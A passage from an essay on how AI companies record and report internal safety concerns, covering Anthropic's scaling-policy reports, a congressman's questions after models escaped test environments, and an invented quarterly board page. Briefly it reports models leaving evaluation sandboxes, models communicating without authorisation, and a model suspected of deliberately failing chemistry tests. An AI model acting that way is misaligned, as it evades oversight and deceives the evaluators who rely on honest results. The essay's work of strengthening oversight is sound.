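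But the board and the Trust normally get the feedback after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The quarterly updates cover only possible breaches of this policy, so an engineer's question about a filter, or three such questions, wouldn't have to appear unless someone thought the company had broken a commitment.

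The policy requires Anthropic to share the full risk report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself. Both measures help with this weakness.

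### "Who had warned the company?"

After a serious incident, outsiders want to know what staff had already said. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gone outside their test environments in three cybersecurity evaluations. US congressman Greg Casar wrote to the company in August, and wrote again on 2 September because he was dissatisfied with the reply. Casar (2026) asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident, and what its rules were for escalating incidents to leadership. He also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, "if anyone", was responsible for reviewing the logs.

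His letter is about those incidents, not the missing filters, but a company could be asked the same questions about either. With a good case record, it could answer most of them in an afternoon.

Casar also pointed to OpenAI's account of its own escape. One of OpenAI's internal teams had seen models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated its significance. OpenAI disclosed the failure on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own evaluations and found an incident from April that had gone undetected for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find a problem it had missed, and a shared warning might have helped the crew approaching Dulles in the same way.

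### Weighing publication against secrecy

Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. Publishing failures within a company also shows staff that raising a question can lead to a change.

There are good reasons to be cautious about disclosing cases. A count of one allegation against an executive in a particular quarter could identify both people involved. Details of a missing filter could help an attacker if other systems still have the fault. People may also hesitate to file a frank report if they expect it to appear in a newspaper.

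Case records, like memos on overrides, can become evidence in court, and one that shows three warnings and no response could badly damage the company's defense. The FAA can promise not to use ASRS reports against pilots, but a company can't promise that a court won't demand its records. Casar's letter shows the risk of disclosure, since some of its sharpest criticism was based on what Anthropic had told him. Mowshowitz, by contrast, trusted the company somewhat more after reading its list of embarrassing failures.

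Fear that a record could be used as evidence against the company is a poor reason not to keep one. Emails and chat messages about the three warnings would exist anyway, and a court could see them without the company's reply. Most of the danger comes from recording a warning and then ignoring it, which a company can avoid by answering the warning. Staff should keep the record factual and make requests for legal advice separately.

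A reasonable compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Staff get short accounts of cases, without names, as soon as the company has fixed the fault. The public gets yearly totals, the definitions used for them and a list of the rules that changed. The company combines any count below five with another. Directors get everything except reports that accuse them, much as SB 53 already requires for anonymous disclosures at large developers.

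### A quarterly page for the board

The example company's board could get one page like this every three months. The tools and figures are invented.

| Safety cases, July to September | |
|---|---|
| Cases received | 52, compared with 47 last quarter. This doesn't show whether our systems became more or less safe. |
| Decisions | 49 on time and 3 late. |
| Oldest open case | 31 working days. A tester suspects that a new model is failing chemistry tests on purpose. The launch remains on hold, and the executive responsible for safety will review the evidence on 16 October. |
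| Overrides | None. |
| What we may be missing | In this year's search of our logs, staff had raised only 14 of the 40 matters that met a trigger. |
| Pattern | Three people asked why a tool's safety filter had blocked nothing. The tools were the coding assistant (off for 11 days), the document search (4 days) and the meeting summariser (19 days). |
| Cause | An update disconnected the filter each time. Our launch rule required a filter test before a tool's first release, but not after an update. |
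| Wider check | We tested all 14 internal tools and found a fourth without a filter. Nobody had reported it. |
| Harm found | None so far. Two people are still reading the old requests to the meeting summariser and will finish by 9 October. |
| Old launch rule | Test the filter before a tool's first release. |
| New launch rule | Before every release or update, send the tool a request that its filter should refuse. If the tool answers it, the release stops. Repeat the test every day. |
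| Who must respond | The head of engineering, who accepted the change on 22 September. It takes effect on 1 October. |
| Disagreement | The head of engineering wanted to exempt small updates. The executive responsible for safety refused, because a small update had disconnected the coding assistant's filter. |
| How we will check | In January, the specialist will compare every update since 1 October with its test result and tell the board about any without one. |
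| Decision for the board | Should the new rule also cover products for customers? The executive responsible for safety recommends that it should. The test would add about ten minutes to each update. |
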